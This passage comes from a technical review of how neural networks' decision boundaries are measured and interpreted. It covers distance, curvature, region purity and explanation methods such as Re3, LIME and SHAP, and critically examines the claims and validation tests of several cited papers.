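They applied this to 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten per class, all of which the networks classified correctly. For each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, they compared a network with ordinary training to one with adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The alterations had a straight-line length of up to 0.5.

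Paiton and colleagues report the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks after changes of various lengths. Dividing these figures by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search found no boundary within each length:

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
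|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

With ordinary training, the closest boundary was within 0.25 for 98 of the 100 images. In the tenth direction, the boundary was within 0.25 for 89 images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. A change of 0.25 spread equally across them moves each value by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the 256-level brightness scale of a standard image file.

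Adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away, raising the median distance in the first direction from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. (The paper's abstract refers to how much distances and curvatures "reduce" after adversarial training, but only the curvatures fell.) Architecture mattered much less. The two ordinary networks had similar distances, and among the adversarially trained networks, the larger one had somewhat longer distances.

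The boundary was usually close between the 50 directions too. As Paiton and colleagues included more directions, the distances along random combinations of them grew smoothly but less than proportionally to the number of directions, and most of the growth came from the first few. But in some cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them. The averages leave out combinations for which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. At least 40% of the combinations remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The boundary is probably farther away along the excluded combinations, so the averages are likely too low.

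Slow growth alone doesn't show that the boundary surrounds an image, because even with a single flat boundary, the typical distance along a random direction grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. The perpendicular directions are better evidence. The shortest change to a flat boundary points straight at it, so any change perpendicular to that one would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. For ten perpendicular directions to reach a flat boundary at about the same distance, the first search would have had to find a change about three times longer than necessary. More likely, the boundary bends, or the boundaries of several classes lie around the image.

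Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary, contrary to what earlier researchers had suggested. The 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, so the boundary could still be far away in most directions. The results also depend on the dataset. On MNIST, distances were much longer, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

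### Curvature

The boundary's curvature affects how far a flat approximation of it remains useful. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an early study of this curvature, used two small networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It found the closest boundary point to each image and measured the boundary's curvature there in every direction. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Its average curvature was negative, which in the convention that Paiton and colleagues use means that the boundary bows outward from the image.

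The decision boundary curved strongly in largely the same directions around different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these directions from the curvature around 100 training images, then added noise to other images. Noise within these directions caused many more errors than equally large noise in the remaining directions.

They also studied whether each class has one connected decision region or many separate ones. For each of 1,000 pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, they found a path between the two on which the class never changed. This held even when one input was random noise that they had altered just enough to get the same class. They checked only sampled points along each path, so they could have missed very short stretches where the class changes. A connected region can still contain a huge number of linear regions, so this result doesn't conflict with the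 fragmentation of linear regions on image data.

Paiton and colleagues confirmed that the decision boundary near images has negative average curvature in networks with ordinary training. They first replaced ReLU with a smooth function, ELU, because a boundary made of flat pieces curves only at its bends. They then measured curvature at up to ten boundary points for each of 50 images. The boundary curved more in the directions they found by search than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

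They also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong. They tested two on spheres, whose curvature is 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, the curvature is 0.1, but a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis was off by 150,000 on average. It treats the gradient as if its length were 1. The 2017 paper prints the same formula, so its results hold only if the code rescaled the gradient first. The other formula, by Poole and colleagues, was off by 0.01. In every test, its error equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, as expected if the formula gives the right curvatures plus an extra zero. With 3,072 dimensions, that error would be negligible.

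### Which classes lie nearby

The search also records which class the network predicts on the other side of each boundary. Paiton and colleagues counted these classes over the 50 directions and computed their entropy, which is higher when the mix is more even. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. It rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. In the larger network, the entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, it fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in that network but rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50.

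Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix of classes as a weaker link between closeness and meaning, since a deer image then borders many classes instead of mainly similar animals. Another explanation is that the adversarially trained network's boundaries are farther away, and more classes may be reachable at longer distances. Comparing the classes within a fixed distance would help separate the two explanations.

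### The choice of norm and space

The distance to the boundary depends on how one measures the size of a change. The point (1, 1) is 0.35 from the boundary by straight-line length, 0.25 by the largest change to any one input, and 0.5 by the sum of the changes. The choice of measure can also change which of two points is closer to the boundary. The point (1.9, −1) is 0.4 from the boundary under all three measures, because only x1 has to change. It is therefore farther from the boundary than (1, 1) by straight-line length, but closer by the sum of the changes.

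Burfitt and colleagues argue that the choice of distance measure matters less in high dimensions. They prove that for a randomly oriented flat boundary, the ratio between the straight-line distance and the largest-change distance hardly varies. With 3,072 inputs it is about 44, so both measures would rank images in nearly the same order. But a trained network's gradients aren't random, and the ratio can differ greatly between an image whose score depends on a few pixels and one whose score depends on the whole picture.

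In tabular data, the distance also depends on the units of the features. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes every change in income a thousand times smaller. Researchers usually standardise the features first, by dividing each by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. The distance from (1, 1) is then 0.50 standard deviations, and the shortest route changes x1 almost exclusively, whereas in the original units it changes both inputs equally. Standardising doesn't help with features that can take only certain values. If a feature records whether someone owns a house as 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 produces an input that can't exist.

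A change can also be unrealistic because it breaks a pattern in the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are shares of a budget, with x1 + x2 = 2 always. The decision boundary is 0.35 from (1, 1), but every budget with two positive shares belongs to class A, so no realistic change reaches the boundary.

Images show something similar. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of a change's length falls within their 200 strongly curved directions:

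| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the class | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The shortest routes to the boundary run largely along directions in which real images differ even less than chance would predict. A short distance in pixels shows that an attacker could change the prediction with a small alteration, but not that the image resembles another class or that ordinary variation between photographs would move it across the boundary.

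Measuring distance in a hidden layer avoids some of the noise in raw pixels, but the closest boundary point may not correspond to any actual input. These distances also depend on how the network divides its scaling between layers, so they are comparable between networks only after rescaling.

### Do distances lose meaning in high dimensions?

Burfitt and colleagues argue that distance-based methods generally fail when there are many input features. They rely on a theorem that, under certain conditions, the difference between the largest and smallest distances in a set of random points becomes negligible compared with the smallest as the number of dimensions grows. Nearly all points are then about equally far apart, so knowing which are closest is of little use.

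Their own figures show that real images are different. For the CIFAR-10 training set, they calculated that the difference between the largest and smallest distance, divided by the smallest, is about 10. They call this small relative to 55.4, the greatest possible distance between two images, but the comparison is not meaningful because the first number is a ratio and the second is a length. A ratio of 10 means the largest distance is 11 times the smallest, which is a wide spread.

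The theorem is also about distances between points, not from a point to a boundary. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the search by Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.1 for five images and none within 2 for three others. These upper bounds on the distance to the boundary differ by a factor of 20 or more, despite the 3,072 dimensions.

As an alternative, Burfitt and colleagues measure how much decision boundary a region contains. They estimate the volume of the layer of points within a distance ε of the boundary. For small ε, this volume is approximately 2ε times the boundary's surface area, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. In the three-unit network, the part of the boundary inside the square where both inputs are between 0 and 2 is a line of length 2.12. With ε = 0.01, the layer has an area of about 0.042, or 1.1% of the square.

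In high dimensions, they estimate this share by sampling:

1. Draw 100,000 random points from the chosen region.
2. At each point, change every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the network's current prediction less likely.
3. Count the points whose class changes.

The count tries only one change per point, so it can miss boundaries, and the result is a lower bound on the volume. Burfitt and colleagues measured two regions: small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around points where the decision boundary crosses the straight line between two training images of different classes.

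For networks with convolutional layers, the volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the settings that gave the best test accuracy, while the volume between classes generally rose over the same settings. Networks without convolutional layers showed no consistent pattern. The abstract's claim that boundary volume is "inversely proportional" to accuracy is therefore too strong.

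The measure still depends on distance, because the share of random points within ε of the boundary is the share whose decision-boundary distance is at most ε. It uses random points instead of samples from a dataset and describes the whole region with a single number, so it can't show which inputs are close to the boundary.

### Language models

Text is discrete, so one can't move a sentence gradually along a gradient to the decision boundary and measure the distance, as one can with an image. Recent work instead measures distance in edits to the text, in the model's internal representations, or in its output probabilities.

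*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measures the distance between sentences in edits, where one edit replaces, inserts or deletes a single character. The paper develops a way to verify that a classifier gives the same label to every sentence within k edits of a given sentence. If the check succeeds, the distance to the decision boundary is at least k + 1 edits. Testing every sentence individually soon becomes impractical as k grows. With 26 letters and a space, a sentence of 100 characters has about 5,300 others one edit away and more than ten million two edits away.

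Edit distance is easy to interpret but unrelated to meaning. A sentiment classifier should change its label when "now good" becomes "not good", which takes one character edit, but not when "film" becomes "movie", which takes five. A short edit distance to the decision boundary is therefore a fault only if the edits preserve the meaning.

The second option is to measure distance in the last hidden layer. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) separates a language model into a part that turns the text into a list of numbers and a final linear layer that computes a score for each possible next token. In the space of these numbers, the region of each token has flat sides. Because the last layer is linear, the linear estimate is exact there:

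- distance to the boundary with token j = (score of the predicted token − score of j) / ‖difference between the two tokens' weights‖

The distance from a last-layer activation to the boundary between the predicted token and another token is the gap between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For example, if the gap is 3 and the difference has length 1.5, the distance is 2. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values over all other tokens. As with images, the closest boundary point may not correspond to any text. In models that normalise the last layer to a roughly fixed length, many points in this space cannot correspond to any text.

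*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models of different sizes by their margins, which measure how far each representation is from a tie between two next tokens. Models with 124 to 160 million parameters had median margins of about 0.5, and larger models had higher ones. The interquartile range of the margins also grew, from 0.63 in small models to 0.75 in large ones, but the share of positions close to a boundary stayed the same. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in language itself. For instance, both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable after "she ordered a cup of", so even a better model can't remove the tie.

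This explanation is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is true by definition. The paper describes the 5% of positions with the smallest margins as a "hard core", and every model has such a 5%. Only the share of positions below a fixed margin can show whether difficult cases persist. Even if that share is constant across the models tested, a larger model might still reduce it.

The third option measures distance using only the output probabilities, not the text or the representation. *Unmask the State* (2026) studies masked diffusion language models, which start from blanked-out text and fill in the tokens over several steps. For each blank, it measures how much the output probabilities would have to change for the top two tokens to tie. It measures this change with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The closest tie gives both tokens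 the average of their probabilities and leaves all other tokens unchanged. For example, tokens with probabilities of 60% and 30% tie at 45%, a distance of 0.05, while tokens with 60% and 10% tie at 35%, a distance of 0.20.

The paper uses this distance to decide when a model should commit to a token and when it should keep the option of revising it. Probabilities are a natural scale for this because the decision depends on the model's current uncertainty. But like the score gap, the distance doesn't measure how much the surrounding text would have to change for the model to choose a different token.

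## Patterns that single-example explanations miss

The distance from an input to the decision boundary measures how much the input must change to alter the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right. Label purity depends on the true labels, but it doesn't measure how close the network came to a different answer. Using both measures distinguishes cases that look the same on only one of them.

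### Reading purity and distance together

A group of samples that the network treats alike, such as the members of a linear region or a cluster, has a label purity and a typical distance between its members and the decision boundary. A distance counts as large or small compared with the distances of other inputs to the same network.

| Label purity | Distance | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
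|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The network separates this group easily | The group is tiny, one class dominates the data, the members share a shortcut, or the network misclassifies them all |
| High | Small | The labels agree, but a small change would alter the prediction | The shortest change is one that never occurs in real data |
| Low | Small | The classes overlap here | The network separates the classes correctly within the group |
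| Low | Large | The network repeats an error, or the labels are wrong | The group is spread over several decision regions |

If the distances come from a search, a large value can also mean that the search missed a closer boundary.

Low purity combined with large distance is the most informative pattern, because it rules out a borderline prediction. If an input x is farther from the decision boundary than from any other member of its group, the boundary cannot pass between x and the others, so the model predicts the same class for the whole group. If label purity is 60%, at least 40% of the group's labels disagree with that prediction.

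In the three-unit network, for example, the point (2, 2) is 1.77 from the decision boundary. If ten samples lie within 0.3 of that point, six labelled A and four labelled B, the network predicts A for all ten, and moving any one of them by less than 1.47 would not change its prediction. Either the network misclassifies four samples or four labels are wrong, and someone has to inspect the samples to find out which. An explanation for one of the samples labelled B would look like the explanations for those labelled A, with weights of 2 and 2 and a score near 5.

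This argument fails if the group is wider than its samples' distances to the decision boundary. For example, a network that acts as a single linear classifier puts two well-separated classes in one linear region, with a purity of 50%, large distances and no errors. Prediction purity distinguishes the two situations, since it is 100% for the ten samples near (2, 2) and 50% for the linear classifier.

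### Different formulas in different regions

Re3 profiles each linear region by averaging each feature's contribution over the test samples in that region. For the Iris network with two hidden layers, Barua and colleagues report that the main virginica region relies on petal length and width, while the main versicolor region relies on sepal length. Two setosa regions use all four features about equally, and four other versicolor regions emphasise sepal width. When contributions are averaged over all flowers, petal measurements dominate. Barua and colleagues conclude that a global average can hide how the network decides in individual regions, and that the network works like a group of specialised classifiers.

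The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The three largest regions hold 21 of the 30 test flowers, in groups of ten, six and five. If the two setosa regions contain all ten setosas, only four flowers remain for the four versicolor regions that emphasise sepal width. Each of those four profiles would then be a single-example explanation, because it would describe only one flower.

The profiles also mix the network's formula with the flowers' measurements. Suppose a region's formula gives petal length a weight of 2 and sepal length a weight of 1, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. A flower with a petal length of 1.5 and a sepal length of 0.2 gets contributions of 3 and 0.2, while a flower with lengths of 0.1 and 1.2 gets 0.2 and 1.2. The prediction seems to depend mostly on petal length for the first flower and sepal length for the second, although the network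 applies the same formula to both.

Barua and colleagues say the network misclassified one flower in the virginica region because it used sepal features instead of petal features. But the network applies the same formula to that flower and the region's nine virginicas, so only their measurements differ. Comparing two regions' coefficients, which Re3 already computes, would show whether the regions follow different rules. A single explanation would give only one flower's contributions.

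### A shortcut through coloured patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, cluster a network's activations at several layers with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearest of K cluster centres. They then group samples by path, which is the sequence of clusters a sample falls in across these layers. An image in cluster 1 at the first of these layers and in cluster 0 at the next two has a path that begins 1→0→0. They compute the purity of each path, and the overall purity of all paths, in the same way as for linear regions.

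They tested the method on a network deliberately trained with a misleading cue. The network classified CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs, each with a coloured patch that was red for cats and blue for dogs in 90% of the training images. Its test accuracy was 96.5% with the same patches but 54% with random colours, so it had learned the patch colours and little about the animals.

With four clustered layers, 24 paths were possible, but three of them contained nearly all of the 10,000 images:

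| Path | Cats | Dogs | Label purity | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | 98.9% | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | 99.1% | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | 50.9% | mixed colours |

Label purity alone doesn't reveal the shortcut, because a network that really recognised cats and dogs would also have pure paths. Overall purity was 0.96 with the original patches and 0.54 with random ones. Both values were almost the same as the corresponding accuracy, so purity added little information.

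Computing purity by patch colour reveals the shortcut. Of the images on the first path, 98.9% are dogs, but 99.96% have a blue patch. At least 50 of the 52 cats on that path have a blue patch, and at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the second path have a red one. These images are on the path that matches their patch colour rather than their animal. To find this, someone has to label patch colour in advance or notice it when looking at the images on each path.

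A single explanation would have raised the same suspicion. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied several gradient-based methods to individual images, nearly all the attribution for red and blue patches fell inside the square. The paths also show how many images are involved, with more than nine in ten on the two colour-coded paths.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's second network classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. One "blond" path contained mostly women against warm, earth-toned backgrounds, including several with brown hair whom the network had misclassified. Another contained platinum-blond portraits against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown. A heat map of one misclassified portrait might highlight the background, but it wouldn't show that the errors are concentrated among images with warm backgrounds. The researchers didn't change the backgrounds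 to test whether these caused the errors.

Paths also changed more readily than predictions did. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the photographs by up to 5% of their width and height, about 81% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while accuracy was 91%. They see this as an early warning of unstable processing. But k-means divides the activations even where there is no natural gap, so an image can change cluster without a meaningful change in how the network processes it.

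### Profiles of class pairs

An explanation of one prediction involves at most a few classes, so it can't show which pairs of classes have the most complicated boundaries. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method called DeepDIG to compare them. It creates realistic images on the boundary between two chosen classes:

1. Train a network to alter images of the first class slightly, so that the classifier assigns them to the second.
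2. Train another network to alter the results slightly, so that the classifier assigns them to the first class again.
3. Halve the line between the two altered images repeatedly, until the two classes have almost equal probabilities.

Because both ends of the line are already close to the boundary, the search rarely runs into a third class. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the search succeeded for 71% of the pairs, compared with 12% when it started from random training images of the two classes.

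To measure the complexity of a decision boundary, Karimi and colleagues draw straight lines between pairs of boundary images and check the predicted class at regular steps. The score is the number of class changes divided by the number of steps, so four changes over 100 steps give 0.04. They computed this for all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. Among the pairs that include 0, the boundary with 9 was the most complex and the boundary with 5 the simplest. They suggest that the boundary with 9 is complex because 0 and 9 share a circular shape, but they didn't test this.

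Karimi and colleagues propose using such profiles to decide which classes need more training data. The confusion matrix, a simpler tool, already counts how often the network mistakes each class for each of the others. The boundary profile would be more useful only if it predicted errors that the confusion matrix doesn't yet show, and they don't compare the two. A complex boundary also isn't necessarily a fault. For one pair of digits, their convolutional network had about twice the complexity score of a fully connected one (0.037 against 0.018) but higher overall test accuracy (98.75% against 97.57%).

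Paiton and colleagues' counts of the classes around each image provide another profile of this kind, based on distance instead of complexity.

### Flip points and distance by direction

In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call any input on the decision boundary a flip point. The closest flip point to an input gives the decision-boundary distance and the direction of the shortest change that reaches the boundary. They collect these directions over a whole training set and identify the features that matter most using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

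In the three-unit network, inputs with x1 above 1.5 and a negative x2 reach the closest flip point by changing x1 alone. Class A inputs with a negative x1 and a positive x2 reach it by changing x2 alone. For the input (1, 1), both features change equally. Each flip point shows only one of these patterns, so seeing all three takes a collection of flip points that haven't been averaged into a single direction.

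One can also fix a direction in advance and measure how far the input has to move along it before the class changes. At (2, 2), lowering x1 alone never changes the class, because an x2 of 2 is enough for class A. The same is true of lowering x2 alone. These directional distances show that either feature is sufficient. The feature scores don't show this. The network's formula gives both features a weight of 2, and their Shapley contributions are 3 each, with (0, 0) as the reference, which suggests only that the prediction depends on both features.

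In *Hold Me Tight!*, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary separately for smooth patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies) in images. The boundary tended to be close in directions that helped distinguish the classes in the training data, and far in the others. When they rearranged the training images so that the useful information moved to other frequencies, the boundary became close at those frequencies instead.

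A short distance to the decision boundary in some direction shows that the network is sensitive to that direction, but the network may not use it to classify real images, since they may vary little along it. It therefore helps to divide the distance by the spread of the data in that direction, as with the features of tabular data.

### Unequal distances between groups

Two groups of people can get equally accurate predictions that are not equally stable. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare groups by the share of correctly classified members whose decision-boundary distance exceeds a threshold. They estimate these distances in image classifiers, including face classifiers, and find gaps between groups.

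Suppose a lender's network is right for 90 of 100 applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, 80 of the 90 correctly classified applicants are more than 0.5 from the decision boundary, and in the second only 50 are. Small errors in recorded income would change more decisions in the second group. Neither the accuracy nor an explanation of any one applicant's prediction would show this.

The gap has several possible causes, and purity helps to distinguish them. If similar applicants in the second group have mixed repayment records, the short distances may reflect real uncertainty. If their records agree, the network's boundary is closer to them than it needs to be to fit the labels. The gap could also arise because the search finds the boundary more accurately for one group than for the other, so the comparison should be repeated with guaranteed lower bounds.

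### Averaging many explanations

The strongest objection to the claim that region analysis reveals patterns that a single explanation misses is that people can examine several explanations instead. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues found two faults in a network by averaging explanations of 30 images, without using purity (*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, 2020).

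The method first finds a boundary point close to the input by repeatedly halving the lines between the input and nearby training samples of the other class. It then generates points around that boundary point, labels them with the network and fits a linear model. For images, it works in a compressed representation and expresses the result in attributes that people have labelled, such as "smiling" or "blurry".

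A network trained to separate photographs of smiling women from all other photographs of celebrities reached 91.5% test accuracy. The average coefficients showed that it used the relevant attributes "male" and "smiling", but also "open mouth" and "blurry", which should not matter. Applying LIME to the same attributes gave the same result. A single image also showed a very similar pattern, so averaging wasn't essential. Blur affects the whole picture, so a heat map of important pixels would have missed it. The remedy was to choose better features rather than to analyse regions. However, an open mouth often accompanies a smile, so some of its apparent effect could belong to "smiling".

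Averaging works less well if the network follows different rules in different places. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also generated images of artificial flowers with a known rule. A flower belongs to class A if it meets two conditions:

- 0.33 × petal length + 0.33 × petal width + 0.33 × colour is below 0.5
- 0.33 × petal length + 0.33 × petal width + 0.33 × sepal length is above 0.4

Larger petals count against class A near the first boundary and in its favour near the second. If half the explanations describe each boundary, the average weights of petal length and petal width are both zero, even though the two features appear in both conditions. One can recover the true weights only by sorting the explanations into groups before averaging.

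Explanations also depend on the method used. On 50 of these flowers, Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared the explanations with the known conditions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction. When they used the better match of the two conditions, their boundary-based method scored 0.925 and the version of LIME scored 0.719. For one patient in a heart disease dataset, the number of major blood vessels counted strongly towards disease according to their method and strongly against it according to LIME. Both can be right, because their method describes the nearest boundary and LIME describes the probabilities around the patient. Averages of the two methods' explanations therefore also describe different things.

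### Grouping explanations into regions

Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, show that Shapley values can credit a feature that the network's local formula ignores. One of their examples uses two formulas, chosen by the sign of x6:

- if x6 is negative, the output is a1·x1 + a2·x2
- if x6 is positive, the output is a3·x3 + a4·x4

When an input has a negative x6, x3 has no effect. If we reveal x3 before x6, the second formula still applies with some probability q, so the expected output changes by q × a3 × (x3 − average x3). If we reveal x6 first, revealing x3 changes nothing. Each order is equally likely, so x3's contribution is half of the change from revealing it first. With q = 0.5, a3 = 4 and an x3 that is 1 above average, its contribution is 1 instead of 0.

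Their general theorem covers independent features and box-shaped regions. Linear regions usually have slanted sides, but the three-unit network shows the same effect. Near (2, −1) the score is 2·x1 − 3, so small changes to x2 don't affect it. If each feature is equally likely to be 2 or −1 in the reference data, the Shapley contributions are 1.25 for x1 and −1.75 for x2, so x2 has the larger contribution in magnitude even though it doesn't appear in the local formula.

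The Shapley value correctly reflects that the score would have been higher if x2 had been 2. But averaging the sizes of such contributions over a region will not recover the region's formula.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, builds regions from the importance of the features:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each sample, record how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature.
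3. Cluster the samples by these lists of differences.
4. Use the average list in each cluster as the explanation of every member.

This approach would avoid the cancellation in the flower example if the two conditions led to different lists. It also weakens the contrast between single examples and regions, because it creates regions by grouping measurements of single samples. But the comparison models are trained separately, so the result describes how useful a feature is for prediction more than how one existing network uses it. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may not make predictions worse, so both seem unimportant.

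### Explanations that guarantee a whole region

Some methods start from one input and describe a region in which every possible input gets the same class. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) derives such a region from a logical proof. For a sample that the network assigns to class A, the method writes the network as a set of constraints and adds two more, that the input equals the sample and that the predicted class is not A. These constraints contradict each other. Craig interpolation then uses the proof of the contradiction to find a broader condition that the sample meets and that still rules out every class except A.

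In the three-unit network, the condition x1 + x2 > 1.5 holds for (1, 1) and guarantees class A. Earlier methods gave a separate range for each feature, such as x1 > 0.75 and x2 > 0.75. These ranges also guarantee class A, but they leave out inputs such as (1.4, 0.2) because they can't express a relationship between features.

Labbaf and colleagues computed explanations for a heart-attack network with 50 hidden units in about 0.04 seconds per patient. These explanations contained 51 inequalities on average, too many for most readers. One setting reduced this to about four but took 17 seconds. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, explanations took around ten seconds each. The usual ones had 209 inequalities, and attempts to shorten them exceeded the two-hour limit for the set of 50 images.

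Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, build an explanation from the inequalities that define the input's linear region. They add the condition that the predicted class has the highest score, then remove any inequality that the others imply. At (1, 1), this leaves x1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 > 1.5. The first two aren't necessary for class A, but they remain because they mark the edge of the linear region. The explanation therefore stops at an activation boundary even where the class continues beyond it. To explain why the network did not choose another class, Woods and colleagues search neighbouring regions until they reach one that contains that class.

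Prediction purity is 100% in these regions by construction, for every possible input and not just sampled ones. This doesn't guarantee label purity, since a network can be consistently wrong throughout a region, and it doesn't show the region's coverage.

### What feature scores leave out

LIME and SHAP don't use the true labels. If someone corrects the four B labels near (2, 2) to A, label purity rises from 60% to 100%, but every explanation stays the same, so averaging the explanations can't reveal that a group has mixed labels. Sorting samples by their explanations and counting the labels in each group would amount to measuring label purity. A list of errors also uses the labels, but purity shows where the errors are concentrated.

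Feature scores can also be identical when distances differ. Take two networks with a single input x, and limit both scores to the range from −1 to 1:

- the first has the score x − 1
- the second has the score 20 × (x − 1.95)

Suppose the data contain only samples at −1 and 2.05. Both networks give them scores of −1 and 1, and the slope at each sample is zero. With these two samples as the reference data, the Shapley contributions are also the same. But the decision boundary is 1.05 from the second sample in the first network and only 0.10 from it in the second network. LIME could detect the difference if its altered copies landed between the samples, but its weights wouldn't give the distance.

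Results on real data support the same conclusion. Using a heart-rhythm classifier with 279 features, Vlassopoulos and colleagues moved test samples in the direction that each explanation indicated. When moved in LIME's direction, 9.9% of the samples never reached the decision boundary. Among the samples that reached it with every method, the average distance was 2.92 along LIME's direction and 1.03 along the direction from their own method, which searches for the boundary.

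## How the diagnostics are validated

Purity and distance can reveal things that feature scores leave out, but only if the numbers are right and mean what their users take them to mean. Validating them involves three separate questions: whether the code computes the quantity correctly, whether the result holds up when things that shouldn't matter change, such as the random starting weights, and whether it tells us anything true about how the network decides.

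A measure can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a program that returned a purity of 100% for every region would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

### What Re3's own tests establish

Barua and colleagues tested Re3's feature scores in several ways, but these tests don't cover purity or distance.

According to the paper, Re3 reproduces every prediction without error. This is a useful check on the code, because a wrongly built mask would usually make A x + D differ from the network's score. But the match follows from algebra for any ReLU network, even one with random weights, so it doesn't show that the network has learned anything. It also doesn't show that the distances are correct, because Re3 could reproduce every score and still divide by the wrong norm, as the paper's printed distance formula does for later layers.

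The next test compares feature rankings. Barua and colleagues averaged each feature's contribution over a dataset, ranked the features, and did the same with LIME and SHAP. Spearman's correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three hidden layers, the results were:

| Dataset (features) | Re3 and LIME | Re3 and SHAP |
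|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seeds (7) | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Phone motion (6) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes survey (16) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The perfect score on Iris is weaker evidence than it seems, because four features have only 24 possible orders and a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The paper's text reports a correlation of 1 on Iris at every depth, but its table gives 0.80 for LIME with two hidden layers, which is the correlation when two neighbouring features in the ranking are swapped.

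Barua and colleagues also report NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. It is at least 0.93 on Spambase, even where Spearman's correlation with LIME is only 0.48. But NDCG can be high for poor rankings. For example, if four features have importances of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the reversed ranking scores 0.61 on a common version of NDCG.

Agreement with LIME and SHAP is weak evidence for Re3, because Barua and colleagues developed Re3 partly on the grounds that these methods are unreliable. If the methods are unreliable, the low correlation on Spambase is also weak evidence against Re3. Some agreement also follows from how the contributions are calculated. If all the data fell in one linear region, SHAP would normally calculate a feature's contribution to the score as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Standardising the inputs makes the average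 zero, so SHAP and Re3 would give the same contributions, however bad the network was.

Barua and colleagues also tested whether important features score higher than unimportant ones. For every dataset except Iris, they used a t-test to compare the five top-ranked features with the five bottom-ranked ones, and they interpret the significant differences as confirmation that Re3 separates important features from unimportant ones. But they chose the groups by importance, so the top group is bound to score higher. Even with random importances, the top five of Spambase's 57 features would score far higher than the bottom five. The phone data have only six features, so the top five and the bottom five share four of them, which probably explains why the difference there was not significant.

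### Perfect stability

For the stability test, Barua and colleagues explained 15 samples from each dataset 50 times, with a different random seed each time. Re3's rankings had a correlation of 1.000 between runs, and its top feature never changed. LIME's correlations ranged from 0.094 on Spambase to 0.732 on the diabetes survey, and SHAP's from 0.508 on Spambase to 0.941 on Iris.

Re3 uses no random numbers once the network is trained, so it always returns the same answer for the same input. This is convenient for debugging, but it doesn't make an explanation correct. An explanation that named petal width as the most important feature for every flower would be just as repeatable. SHAP's instability also comes partly from the choice to sample subsets of features. Iris has only four features, and therefore 16 subsets, so the Shapley values could be computed exactly and would also be stable.

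The 50 runs do not test two other kinds of stability that would be more informative about purity and distance. A second network trained on the same data might divide the samples differently, and a second sample of data might give the same regions different purities.

### Do the same regions appear in new data?

Barua and colleagues come closest to testing the regions themselves when they count how many of the regions that test samples occupy also contain training samples. The table shows how many do not:

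| Dataset | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0 of 8 | 2 of 11 |
| Seeds | 2 of 15 | 8 of 25 |
| Phone motion | 2 of 58 | 86 of 722 |
| Diabetes survey | 0 of 14 | 77 of 1,035 |
| Spambase | 6 of 139 | 235 of 507 |

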